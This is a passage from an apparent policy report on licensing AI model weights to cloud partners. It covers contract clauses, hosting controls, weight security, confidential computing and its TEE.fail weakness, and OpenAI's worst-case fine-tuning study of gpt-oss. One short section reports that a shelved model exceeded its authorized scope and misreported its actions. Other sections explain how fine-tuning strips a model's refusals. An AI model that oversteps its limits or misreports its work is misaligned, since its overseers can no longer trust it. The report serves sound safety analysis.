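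A limit like this restricts little at first, but more as developers train larger models. Suppose the limit is ten times the computation used to train the largest model of 2025, and developers quadruple the computation they use every year. The leading models would then reach the limit in about 20 months. The companies have not published the actual figure or said whether Microsoft must stop at the limit or can exceed it with OpenAI's consent.

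It is also unclear whether the limit includes the computation OpenAI already used to train the weights. Microsoft could fine-tune the finished weights with a small fraction of that computation, so a limit that counts only Microsoft's own training would hardly affect it. Microsoft would reach the limit much sooner if OpenAI's computation also counted. A developer that wants to restrict derivative models should therefore specify whether the limit includes the original training.

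The October agreement also said that OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria". OpenAI needed this term because it had promised Microsoft exclusive rights, which are worth much less if anyone can download the same model. The criteria are not public. They probably set an upper limit on capability, to protect the value of Microsoft's license, but the wording could also describe a minimum. OpenAI had released gpt-oss in August, before it announced the permission. A developer that sells exclusive rights may lose the freedom to publish its own weights unless it reserves that freedom in the license.

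### What the April 2026 amendment changed

Exclusivity broke down over a deal with Amazon. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that nothing in their relationship had changed. They said Microsoft kept its exclusive license, the AGI definition and process were the same, and Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which process each request independently of earlier ones. OpenAI could therefore build other kinds of products with Amazon, but any stateless requests to its models had to run on Azure.

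This was a narrow distinction for a large business to depend on. Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious* reports that in March Microsoft was considering legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion deal with Amazon. According to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud was the immediate reason for the renegotiation.

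The amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April made Microsoft's license non-exclusive, so OpenAI may license the same models to others. It also lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. In return, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft revise AI pact* (2026). The Decoder reports that this share was 20 percent of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap. By October 2026, Google Cloud was preparing to offer three OpenAI models, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI To Bring AI Models To Google Cloud*.

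Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The evidence supports this well for the payments, which now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and fairly well for the license to models and products, which has a fixed end date and no AGI condition. But the companies did not mention the expert panel, research IP, the safety guardrails, the compute thresholds or the permission to publish open weights.

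An amendment normally leaves the terms it doesn't change in force, so some or all of these may survive. Several of them would no longer work as written if the companies had abolished the AGI process:

- Research IP would still have an end date, because Microsoft's rights were due to last no later than 2030 in any case.
- The guardrails applied to post-AGI models. Without a way to establish AGI, nobody could say which models those were.
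- The compute thresholds applied until OpenAI declared AGI. Without a declaration, they might last for the whole term, or they might have gone along with the rest of the AGI terms.
- The limit on open weights protected an exclusive license that no longer exists, though Microsoft may still have wanted to keep it.

If the guardrails are gone, the published terms contain no safety condition. A developer can avoid this by tying safety terms to something that will outlast a commercial renegotiation, such as the model's measured ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the parties later dropped AGI from the payment terms, the safety terms could still be triggered.

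### When the developer withholds a model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Mediafax article relaying a Reuters report, says the model fell short in internal tests of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and told users accurately what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model behaved more deceptively than the previous version. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company holds models to an extremely high standard of safety and alignment before releasing them to users.

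If Microsoft had asked for the weights anyway, to use in Copilot, it could have pointed out that its license covers OpenAI's IP for "models and products" through 2032, and that the published wording does not require OpenAI to have released a model first. OpenAI could have replied that the phrase, which the announcements don't define, means models it offers.

The October definition of research IP helps Microsoft more than OpenAI. If the October terms survive, research IP includes models meant only for internal use, and Microsoft has rights to it through 2030 unless the panel verifies AGI first. OpenAI therefore couldn't withhold a shelved model during that period by saying it is now meant only for internal use. Microsoft probably wanted this term to stop OpenAI from keeping its best models for itself. The term might also give Microsoft access to a model that OpenAI considers unsafe to release,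 though the right to study a model may not include the right to sell it.

If the October terms on research IP no longer apply, the question is whether GPT-6.1 Astra was ever an internal model. OpenAI built it for public products but changed its mind after testing. The published wording refers to what a model is "intended" for, but gives no date for judging that intention.

The published terms also give OpenAI little basis for refusing on safety grounds. The guardrails apply only to post-AGI models, so they would cover GPT-6.1 Astra only if someone had established AGI before it. The promise to ship products first on Azure doesn't help Microsoft, because it takes effect only when OpenAI ships something. The companies also haven't published any term on when OpenAI must deliver weights, and Microsoft's right to use a model is worth little if it has no copy and can't demand one.

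The private contract may settle all of this, and OpenAI and Microsoft have at least coordinated a cautious release before. When OpenAI began a limited rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Sweetman and Moneypenny (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) announced that Microsoft would also start with a limited access program. But both companies wanted to sell that model, and coordination would be harder if only the developer wanted to hold back.

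A developer could prevent the dispute by licensing only models it has already released to its own customers and listing each one by name. Naming only the model family would not be enough, because a license to "GPT-6.1" could have covered both GPT-6.1 Sol, which CoinGape includes among the models going to Google Cloud, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

The partner could reasonably object that such a clause lets a developer call a model unsafe, keep it from the partner and use it to build competing products. One answer is to let the developer withhold a model on safety grounds only while it also keeps the model out of its own products. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would appear to meet that condition, since the company cancelled the release in ChatGPT and Codex too. The partner might still want an outside expert to review the test results if the hold lasts more than a few months.

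### What cloud partners obtain

To study how such partnerships affect competition, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the companies behind three of them to provide information in January 2024: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Its staff published their report a year later. The FTC could demand documents that outsiders rarely see, but its staff described the confidential terms only in general language.

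The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired financial stakes along with, to varying degrees, shares of revenue, rights to be consulted, some control over the developers' decisions and some exclusivity. They also gained access to the developers' IP and to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for a developer to change partners and could give the cloud companies information that their competitors lack.

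The study did not address safety or find that any of the partnerships broke the law. But a developer that depends on its partner for computing power is in a weak position to insist on safety terms. It may hesitate to withhold a model from the company that runs its servers and owns part of its business. This is a reason for the developer to settle those terms before committing most of its computing budget to one partner.

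ChatGPT users have also sued Microsoft over exclusive terms, claiming that it harmed OpenAI by forcing the company to use only Microsoft's cloud. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the rest of the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### Enforcing rules against the partner's customers

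When a partner sells access to a model, its customers have no contract with the developer. If one of them uses the model for fraud, the developer can complain to the partner but ordinarily can't sue the customer for breach of contract.

For some of the models it sells through Foundry, its service for building AI applications, Microsoft writes customer terms that let the model's developer enforce its own rules. Anyone who uses Grok, for example, must follow the acceptable use policy of xAI, the company that makes it. The terms name xAI as an "intended third-party beneficiary with the right to enforce" that policy, so xAI can take a customer to court directly even though the customer signs only with Microsoft.

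Microsoft does the same for Meta's Llama models and for Black Forest Labs' image models. Black Forest Labs' terms are the strictest. A customer that builds an application on one of its models must bind its own users to equally protective rules, and must immediately cut off any user Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects of breaking them. The customer must also filter or review the output for unlawful content and monitor for abuse. Any breach ends the customer's license automatically.

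The Mistral models in Foundry also come with rules, including a ban on bypassing the moderation system. But Microsoft's customer terms do not name Mistral as a beneficiary with the right to enforce them itself. Mistral may have other protection in its own contract with Microsoft.

A developer with the right to sue still has to find out who broke the terms. Microsoft runs the service, so it is better placed than xAI to notice suspicious use, but the clause doesn't require it to report what it sees. A lawsuit also takes longer than closing an account. The right to sue is therefore most useful against identifiable companies with money to lose, such as one that openly builds a prohibited product. The developer needs the partner to act against anonymous criminals. The clause also covers only the partner's customers, so a developer needs separate terms for the partner's own use of the model.

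### The clauses a developer must settle

The effect of the license's other terms depends on how it defines the covered models. A license that runs for years, like Microsoft's, includes models that don't exist when the parties sign, so the developer promises access before anyone knows what those models can do. The developer can instead license existing models by name and add each new one after testing. The partner will accept this more readily if the developer promises to add, within a fixed time, every model it sells elsewhere. The definition should also cover corrected versions, so that the partner has to install them and retire the faulty ones.

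The parties need to decide whether the partner may modify the weights, and for what purposes. Adapting a model to medical language raises different concerns from training it to attack computer networks, so the license can permit some kinds of fine-tuning and require consent for the rest. The Black Forest Labs terms define a derivative to include any modified version of the model, whether or not copyright law would consider it one. Without such wording, a partner could argue that a heavily fine-tuned model is no longer the developer's. A ban on modifying the weights does not prevent distillation, which Black Forest Labs prohibits separately.

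Sublicensing terms determine who else can get a copy. A large partner may want to pass the weights to subsidiaries, contractors, or a local company that runs data centers for it in another country. Each transfer gives the weights to an organization the developer didn't choose. The simplest rule is that the partner may sell access to the model but may not pass on the weights without the developer's written consent. The same rules should bind anyone who receives the weights, and the developer should be able to enforce those rules directly, as xAI can against Foundry customers.

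A safety review before deployment should cover the partner's products as well as the model. A model that is safe in a chat window may be dangerous in a product that lets it send emails and run programs unattended. The license should specify which tests the partner has to run, what results would block a launch, and who decides if the companies disagree, rather than just requiring "appropriate safety guardrails." If the developer discovers a serious flaw after launch, it also needs the right to suspend the model, with a deadline in hours or days for the partner to comply. Partners will want to limit this right because their customers may depend on the model, so the clause should specify what evidence justifies a suspension.

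The license should specify a security standard for the weights, where the partner may store them, and who may have access. It should also require the partner to report a suspected theft quickly. Compensation cannot undo a theft, so the developer gains more from checking the partner's security before delivery than from a large penalty afterward.

The right to audit lets the developer check whether the partner is keeping its other promises. An auditor might need to see the list of copies and derivative models, the records of who had access to the weights, and the results of the safety tests. The partner may refuse to show these to a developer that competes with it, and it has to protect its customers' data. An independent auditor can help with both problems by reporting only violations to the developer. The same auditor could check at the end of the license whether the partner has handled its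 copies as the contract requires, but only if the audit right continues after the license expires.

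## Keeping safety control over weights that a partner runs

A license sets out what a partner may do with the weights, but the partner's staff install them, keep the logs and maintain the servers. The developer's practical control depends on how much of this work it can see or block. Amazon and Microsoft already run other companies' models, and their documentation describes how the work is usually divided.

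### Who does what on Bedrock and Azure

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and others through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's documentation, AWS owns and operates a separate account for each model developer in each region. After the developer delivers its model, AWS copies the model and the software that runs it into that account. The developer can't access the account, so it can't see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers.

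AWS also runs the safeguards outside the model. It automatically checks for signs of abuse, and customers can add their own filters. The developer mainly contributes the refusals it trained into the weights. AWS asks first-time users of Anthropic's models to describe their plans and shares the answers with Anthropic, so the developer may learn something about customers before they start.

Bedrock is therefore closer to a licensed copy confined to one platform than to a deployment the developer manages in a partner's cloud. But these are standard terms, and the developer of an unusually dangerous model could negotiate for more information.

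Microsoft has a similar arrangement for what it calls Azure Direct Models. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, describes these as third-party models that Microsoft hosts and serves from its own infrastructure. Microsoft states in its privacy documentation that its service for OpenAI's models doesn't connect to any service OpenAI operates, and that OpenAI can't see customers' prompts or the answers. Microsoft filters both, and may keep suspicious material for up to 30 days for its staff to review. Customers with sensitive data can ask Microsoft to switch off this review or loosen the filters, and Microsoft decides whether to agree.

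| | Models on Bedrock | OpenAI's models on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the working copy | AWS | Microsoft |
| Who can examine prompts and answers | The customer and AWS's automated checks | The customer, Microsoft's automated checks and, for flagged material, Microsoft's staff |
| Who runs the filters | AWS and the customer | Microsoft, with some settings left to the customer |
| Who installs a new version | AWS, after the developer delivers it | Microsoft, after OpenAI delivers it |
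| What the developer learns about misuse | What AWS passes on | What Microsoft passes on |

On its own service, OpenAI can read a suspicious conversation, check what else the account has done, and use attacks it finds to train the model to refuse better. It can't see the conversations or accounts on Azure. OpenAI learns of a new way around the model's refusals there only if Microsoft reports it or the same method turns up on OpenAI's own service.

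Microsoft's terms for Black Forest Labs' image models make customers give up any claim against Black Forest Labs over inadequate content filtering. The waiver limits the developer's liability for failures it may not be able to prevent, but doesn't help it discover them.

A developer also cannot install a new version on its own. Microsoft was still adding OpenAI models to its platform in November 2026, when chief executive Satya Nadella welcomed GPT-6.2, according to NDTV Profit's *Co-Pilot Workspaces To Agent 365 Business Analytics* (2026). But cloud companies usually keep older versions, even flawed ones, running for months because customers have built products on them.

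### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 publicly until March 2023.

The test became widely known in June 2024, when The New York Times reported the claims of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He said he had heard that Microsoft skipped the approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after reports of Bing behaving strangely. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

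Microsoft's correction is therefore the best evidence for the central claim. Other details are less certain. In November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about rude answers from a Bing chatbot called Sydney, but it is unclear whether GPT-4 wrote them. Keach Hagey reports in a 2025 biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

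The companies had a rule, but Microsoft's systems did not enforce it. Microsoft had a working copy of the model and could connect it to Bing whether or not the board had met. A technical approval step might have prevented this, for example by blocking the server from loading a new model until both companies had approved that version and that use. The companies also lacked a reliable way to tell OpenAI's directors that a test had gone ahead. A shared record of which versions were running, and in which products, would have let OpenAI notice the test without relying on someone to mention it.

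An approval step has to cover small tests as well as full launches. Companies often try a product on a small share of users to find out whether it is ready. Staff may not think of this as a release, but it already exposes the public to the model. If the license requires approval only for "deployment", the parties should say whether that includes a trial on one percent of users in one country.

### The Mistral leak

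On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral AI offered only as a hosted service. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the file came from his company. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it.

The leaked file was quantized, meaning it used fewer bits per weight so that it would fit on smaller machines. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly" to a few customers. If so, the leak was less serious than the theft of Mistral's best model would have been, though Mensch had an obvious reason to play it down. He suggested on the file's Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and didn't publicly demand that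 Hugging Face remove the file.

Mistral had given the file a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy to the customer who received it. A watermark may discourage a leaker who knows about it, but it can't stop the upload or disable copies that others have downloaded. There was no barrier between using the model and copying its file, and the customer's employee could apparently do both.

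Mistral could have offered early customers hosted access, or an encrypted copy if they needed to run the model on their own machines. Stricter rules for the customer's staff, such as requiring two people to approve any export of the weights, would also have helped. A contractual ban on redistribution would still have been useful because it gives the developer a claim against the customer, but it would not stop an employee who is willing to leak the file anonymously.

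### Why each extra holder adds exposure

RAND, an American research institute, published the most widely used scale for weight security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws, and defines five security levels by the attackers each level can probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
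|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an opportunity | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. Letting a partner run the weights adds both systems and people. The partner has its own administrators, repair staff and software suppliers, and any of them could give an attacker a way in.

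An attacker can also target the least protected copy of the weights. If the developer protects its copy at level 4 and the partner protects an identical copy at level 2, the weights are only protected at level 2, however much more the developer spends on its own security.

The risk of theft grows with the number of holders, even if all of them are equally secure. If each holder has a probability *p* of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* holders has its copy stolen is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2 percent, the annual risk is 2 percent with one holder, about 6 percent with three and about 18 percent with ten. Real thefts aren't fully independent, because one flaw in widely used software could expose several holders at once, but each new holder adds some weaknesses that the others don't have.

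The amount of training compute at stake is also growing. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) reports that Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days. That is about 14.6 million chip-hours, seven times what OpenAI reported for the larger gpt-oss model, and Microsoft's chips were newer.

Developers have since started to use RAND's levels in their policies. The 2025 versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security equivalent to level 2 for certain dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. RAND considered level 5 out of reach in 2024, but the SL5 Task Force has been working on what it would require.

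These policies do little if they cover only the developer's own buildings. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable model, intended to stop most attackers apart from states and sophisticated insiders. Its policy at the time also required it to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a post there that Anthropic was probably falling short, because people inside the cloud companies that run Claude could probably access the weights. Outsiders can't easily check this because it depends on confidential details of the cloud companies' security. But Habryka's argument applies to any developer that promises protection against corporate spies while a large competitor runs its servers.

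### Letting a partner run a model it can't copy

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and while they travel over a network. It doesn't protect them from the partner that runs the model, because the chips need the decrypted weights to calculate an answer. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs, using special hardware to isolate a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the administrators who control the operating system.

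A developer could use it with a partner as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the partner the encrypted file. It keeps the key on its own server.
2. The partner starts an approved program inside the protected part of its machine. The hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The developer's server sends the machine a random number. The chip puts this number and the hash into a report and signs it with a secret key that is unique to the chip. This process is called remote attestation. The random number prevents the partner from reusing an old report.
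4. The developer's server checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares the hash with its list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the weights' key in a form that only the protected program can read. The program decrypts the weights and starts answering prompts.
6. If the software has changed, or the developer no longer permits the use, the server refuses to send the key.

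With this setup, the developer can protect filters as well as weights. If the approved program includes a filter for requests about biological weapons, the partner can't remove it without changing the program's hash and losing access to the key. The developer can also decide whether the program allows fine-tuning. In the Indian test, a system like this could have prevented Microsoft from connecting GPT-4 to Bing if OpenAI had held the key and the approved program had worked only with approved products.

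Withholding the key doesn't stop a machine that already has it. To withdraw a model quickly, the developer has to design the program to renew its permission at intervals, perhaps every 24 hours, and to delete the decrypted weights if the server denies renewal. A shorter interval gives the developer more control but makes the partner's service more dependent on the developer's server.

A partner may reasonably refuse to let a rival switch off its products at any time. One compromise could be to split the key that unlocks the model into three shares, any two of which are enough, and give one each to the developer, the partner and an independent organization. If the developer withheld its share over a safety concern, the independent organization would decide whether the partner could keep running the model.

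With confidential computing, the developer can't see how people use the model unless the approved program sends reports. Customers may object to such reports, since many choose a cloud company so that the developer won't see their data. Confidential computing doesn't prevent distillation either.

It also assumes that the partner doesn't physically tamper with the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device they built for under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the secret keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with these keys can make a machine appear to be running approved software in a protected area when it isn't. The researchers showed that this could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips,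 which relies partly on the processor. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, don't count physical attacks of this kind among the threats their products are meant to stop.

Confidential computing protects better against a hacker who has stolen an administrator's password, or a curious employee without access to the server room, than against a partner that owns the machines and can open them whenever it likes. A developer that worries about the partner still needs inspections, cameras and tamper-evident hardware, and the right to audit them. A large cloud company would risk its reputation by attacking its own servers, so the remaining risk may be acceptable with such a partner. It would be harder to accept with a company in a country whose government might order the attack.

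Developers have made limited use of the technology with frontier models. Nvidia added it to its H100 chip, and in 2024 Microsoft began renting out protected machines, each with one H100 and 94 gigabytes of chip memory. A model as large as MAI-Base-2 would need at least 15 such chips even at 4 bits per weight, so the protection would also have to cover the connections between chips. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, can encrypt those connections.

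The clearest commercial example is Google, which since 2025 has let customers run its Gemini models in their own data centers, using confidential computing on Nvidia hardware to protect both the customer's data and Google's model. Anthropic published research on a similar design in 2025, but running a whole service on such a design takes much more than publishing it. Bedrock's standard arrangement relies on AWS's own controls over its accounts and doesn't require the developer to approve each machine.

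### Microsoft's Licensed Weights

In November 2026, around its Ignite conference on the 17th, Microsoft introduced Licensed Weights, a program that lets customers adapt the weights of its own MAI models without Microsoft publishing them. On the day of the conference, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) presented new models for coding, security and other tasks.

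Microsoft intends to offer certain weights to trusted customers, according to NetNewsLedger's *Microsoft introduces new AI models for coding and security* (2026). The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports that these customers can fine-tune the models for their businesses. Customers may run the models only in Azure, according to Dobler's *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (2026). Maldonado's *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (2026) adds that the adapted model runs in the customer's own Azure environment, and reports that AT&T cut its costs to one-fiftieth this way.

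This gives the customer more control than hosted access does, because the customer can change the model's behavior and run its own version, but less than a download would, because the weights stay in data centers that Microsoft operates. As licensor, Microsoft keeps at least three powers: it chooses who gets the weights, decides which models to include, and limits where they run. As the cloud provider, it can presumably also suspend a customer's account, which would stop the adapted model and everything else the customer runs there.

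Other powers depend on details that The Indian Express and NetNewsLedger don't report: who holds the encryption keys, whether Microsoft can read prompts, and whether it can replace a flawed model after the customer has adapted it. Who holds the keys affects the other two. If the customer's administrators can open the weights file on a rented machine, they can probably also copy it out of Azure, and the Azure rule then depends only on the customer's promise. If Microsoft keeps the file inside a managed service that accepts training data and returns a working model, a technical barrier helps enforce the rule.

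Microsoft's terms for other developers' models in Foundry show how a license can build on such a barrier. Customers may modify Black Forest Labs' models only as far as the service enables it, or with Black Forest Labs' express permission. Their licenses from Black Forest Labs also end when their agreements with Microsoft do. Such a license is easy to enforce when the customer never received the weights.

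Under the terms for Mistral's models, Mistral keeps ownership of the underlying model, including any modifications or enhancements to it, but makes no claim to what customers develop to customize it. Fine-tuning mixes the two in one set of weights, so a customer might own its improvements and still be unable to use them without the original. Microsoft would have a similar advantage over a Licensed Weights customer that wanted to leave Azure, because the customer couldn't take the adapted model with it. This restriction helps keep the weights secure, and it also keeps the customer paying for Microsoft's servers.

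Microsoft has been less restrictive before. In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* announced that MAI models would also be available on Fireworks and Baseten, two companies that run models for others, and that developers could tune the weights themselves. Those companies would presumably need copies of the weights. The same post described a medical model that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, would own and deploy in its own environment before other organizations got access through Foundry. A customer that owns its model has much less reason to accept Microsoft's restrictions than one that rents a copy. The Azure-only rule is therefore a choice Microsoft made for this program, not a fixed policy for everything it builds.

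Fine-tuning creates the greatest safety risk in the program, because a customer can train away a model's refusals even if the weights stay in Azure. Microsoft could screen the training data or test each adapted model before it runs. According to The Indian Express, the company has limited initial access to its new security model to a small group of customers. It would have good reason to limit fine-tuning of that model even more strictly.

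Microsoft also has to decide which version of a model to license. Exame reported in October that Microsoft planned to license the weights of MAI-Base-2 to trusted partners through Foundry, while the model was still in post-training. During post-training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A partner that received weights from before this stage would get a model with few or no trained refusals and would have to add its own.

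OpenAI couldn't easily set up the same program with Microsoft as the customer. The Azure rule gives Microsoft practical control because Microsoft owns both the weights and the data centers, but when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, it does so on Microsoft's machines. A developer without its own cloud would have to rent servers that it controls and require its partner to use the model there, or rely on confidential computing and accept its vulnerability to physical attacks.

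## Testing a model for open release and making its safeguards last

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to judge the danger before release. Because other people may later make versions that differ greatly from the one it tests, the developer needs to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. It can also try to build hard-to-remove safeguards into the weights.

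### Why release-day behavior is a poor guide

Developers of open models have often estimated misuse risk by measuring how frequently the finished model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, but a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show how differently a released model and a modified version can score. One test asks for long answers about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure what it could do without refusals. OpenAI then trained a version that would comply and that knew more biology, and this version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

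Safeguards can also fail by accident. When a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents, the training may change weights that the safeguards depend on. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The protection quickly wore off after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The paper also cites earlier work, including Qi and colleagues (2023), that found the same problem with other safeguards.

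A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its medical notes could unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. The developer's published safety results no longer apply to the fine-tuned version, so the hospital should repeat the tests. The developer should also test the model after some harmless fine-tuning, because far more people will fine-tune it for harmless purposes than attack it.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

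Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version it could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. The attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a model as good from scratch.

This describes a well-funded team rather than a lone criminal. But if the team published its modified weights, a lone criminal could download them.

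OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines a "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The study covered biology and cyberattacks but left out the framework's third area, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to the High level there.

OpenAI used its own advanced training software to make one version of the model as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in hacking. It also found that extra training could reduce refusals to nearly zero without harming the model's general ability, so refusals would have done little to stop the assumed attacker.

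The study compared the modified versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. If the modified versions were no better than o3, they were probably below High too. For biology, the study also compared them with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to estimate the release's marginal risk.

| Test | Human score for comparison | Result for the modified gpt-oss-120b |
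|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, but within the margin of error of the open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on lab knowledge | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |
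| Professional-level hacking challenges | None | Three points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | None | No model succeeded without help |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

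The extra training made much less difference in hacking than in biology. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker on a live network, but not someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program.

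OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also concludes that the release was unlikely to add much to the biological capabilities of open models.

The test with unpublished lab procedures is the main reason to doubt this second conclusion. Scientists wrote 52 procedures from their own lab work, with details that are not online, so a model could not have memorized the answers. On this test, gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models even before OpenAI modified it. OpenAI treated it as one test among several, but it may be the closest to the help a novice would need in a lab. On the other hand, OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

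OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. It declined to use more elaborate supporting software in every test because it expected little benefit. The reviewers improved the study, but OpenAI did not ask them to approve the release.

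### What attackers could gain after release

The study estimated what a well-funded attacker could do with gpt-oss in August 2025. The published weights stay the same, but attackers can combine them with whatever software, data and training methods appear later.

OpenAI looked for easy ways to make gpt-oss better at hacking and biology. For hacking, it trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger model and had it choose among several actions at each step. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points. In biology, asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. An attacker would therefore have needed a better method than these to improve the model much further.

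Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may exist. Their training data was limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and they did not test whether much more training on biology texts would add to the model's knowledge. Better supporting software might also fix the general weaknesses that held the model back in hacking. Casper and colleagues point out that small amounts of fine-tuning and longer reasoning have raised some models well above their advertised capabilities, and that researchers don't understand this effect well in open models.

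The finding that gpt-oss was below High can become outdated, even though the weights can't change. A developer should leave some room below its threshold for later improvements, and should retest its published weights when attackers get much better methods. The developer can't recall the model, but it can use the results to warn defenders and check whether it left enough room.

Attackers also get better open models to start from. Someone planning an attack in late 2026 would probably choose a newer model over gpt-oss, so gpt-oss adds less to the danger as time passes. This supports OpenAI's claim about marginal risk, but it doesn't make the attacker any less dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk as well.

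### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model based only on the test that uses unpublished lab procedures. The threshold and the number of questions below come from the gpt-oss study. The two model scores are invented, but they rank the models in the order OpenAI found.

| | Correct answers out of 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, based on 12 experts | About 19 | 36.4% |
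| Candidate after worst-case modification | 16 | 30.8% |
| Best existing open model | 10 | 19.2% |

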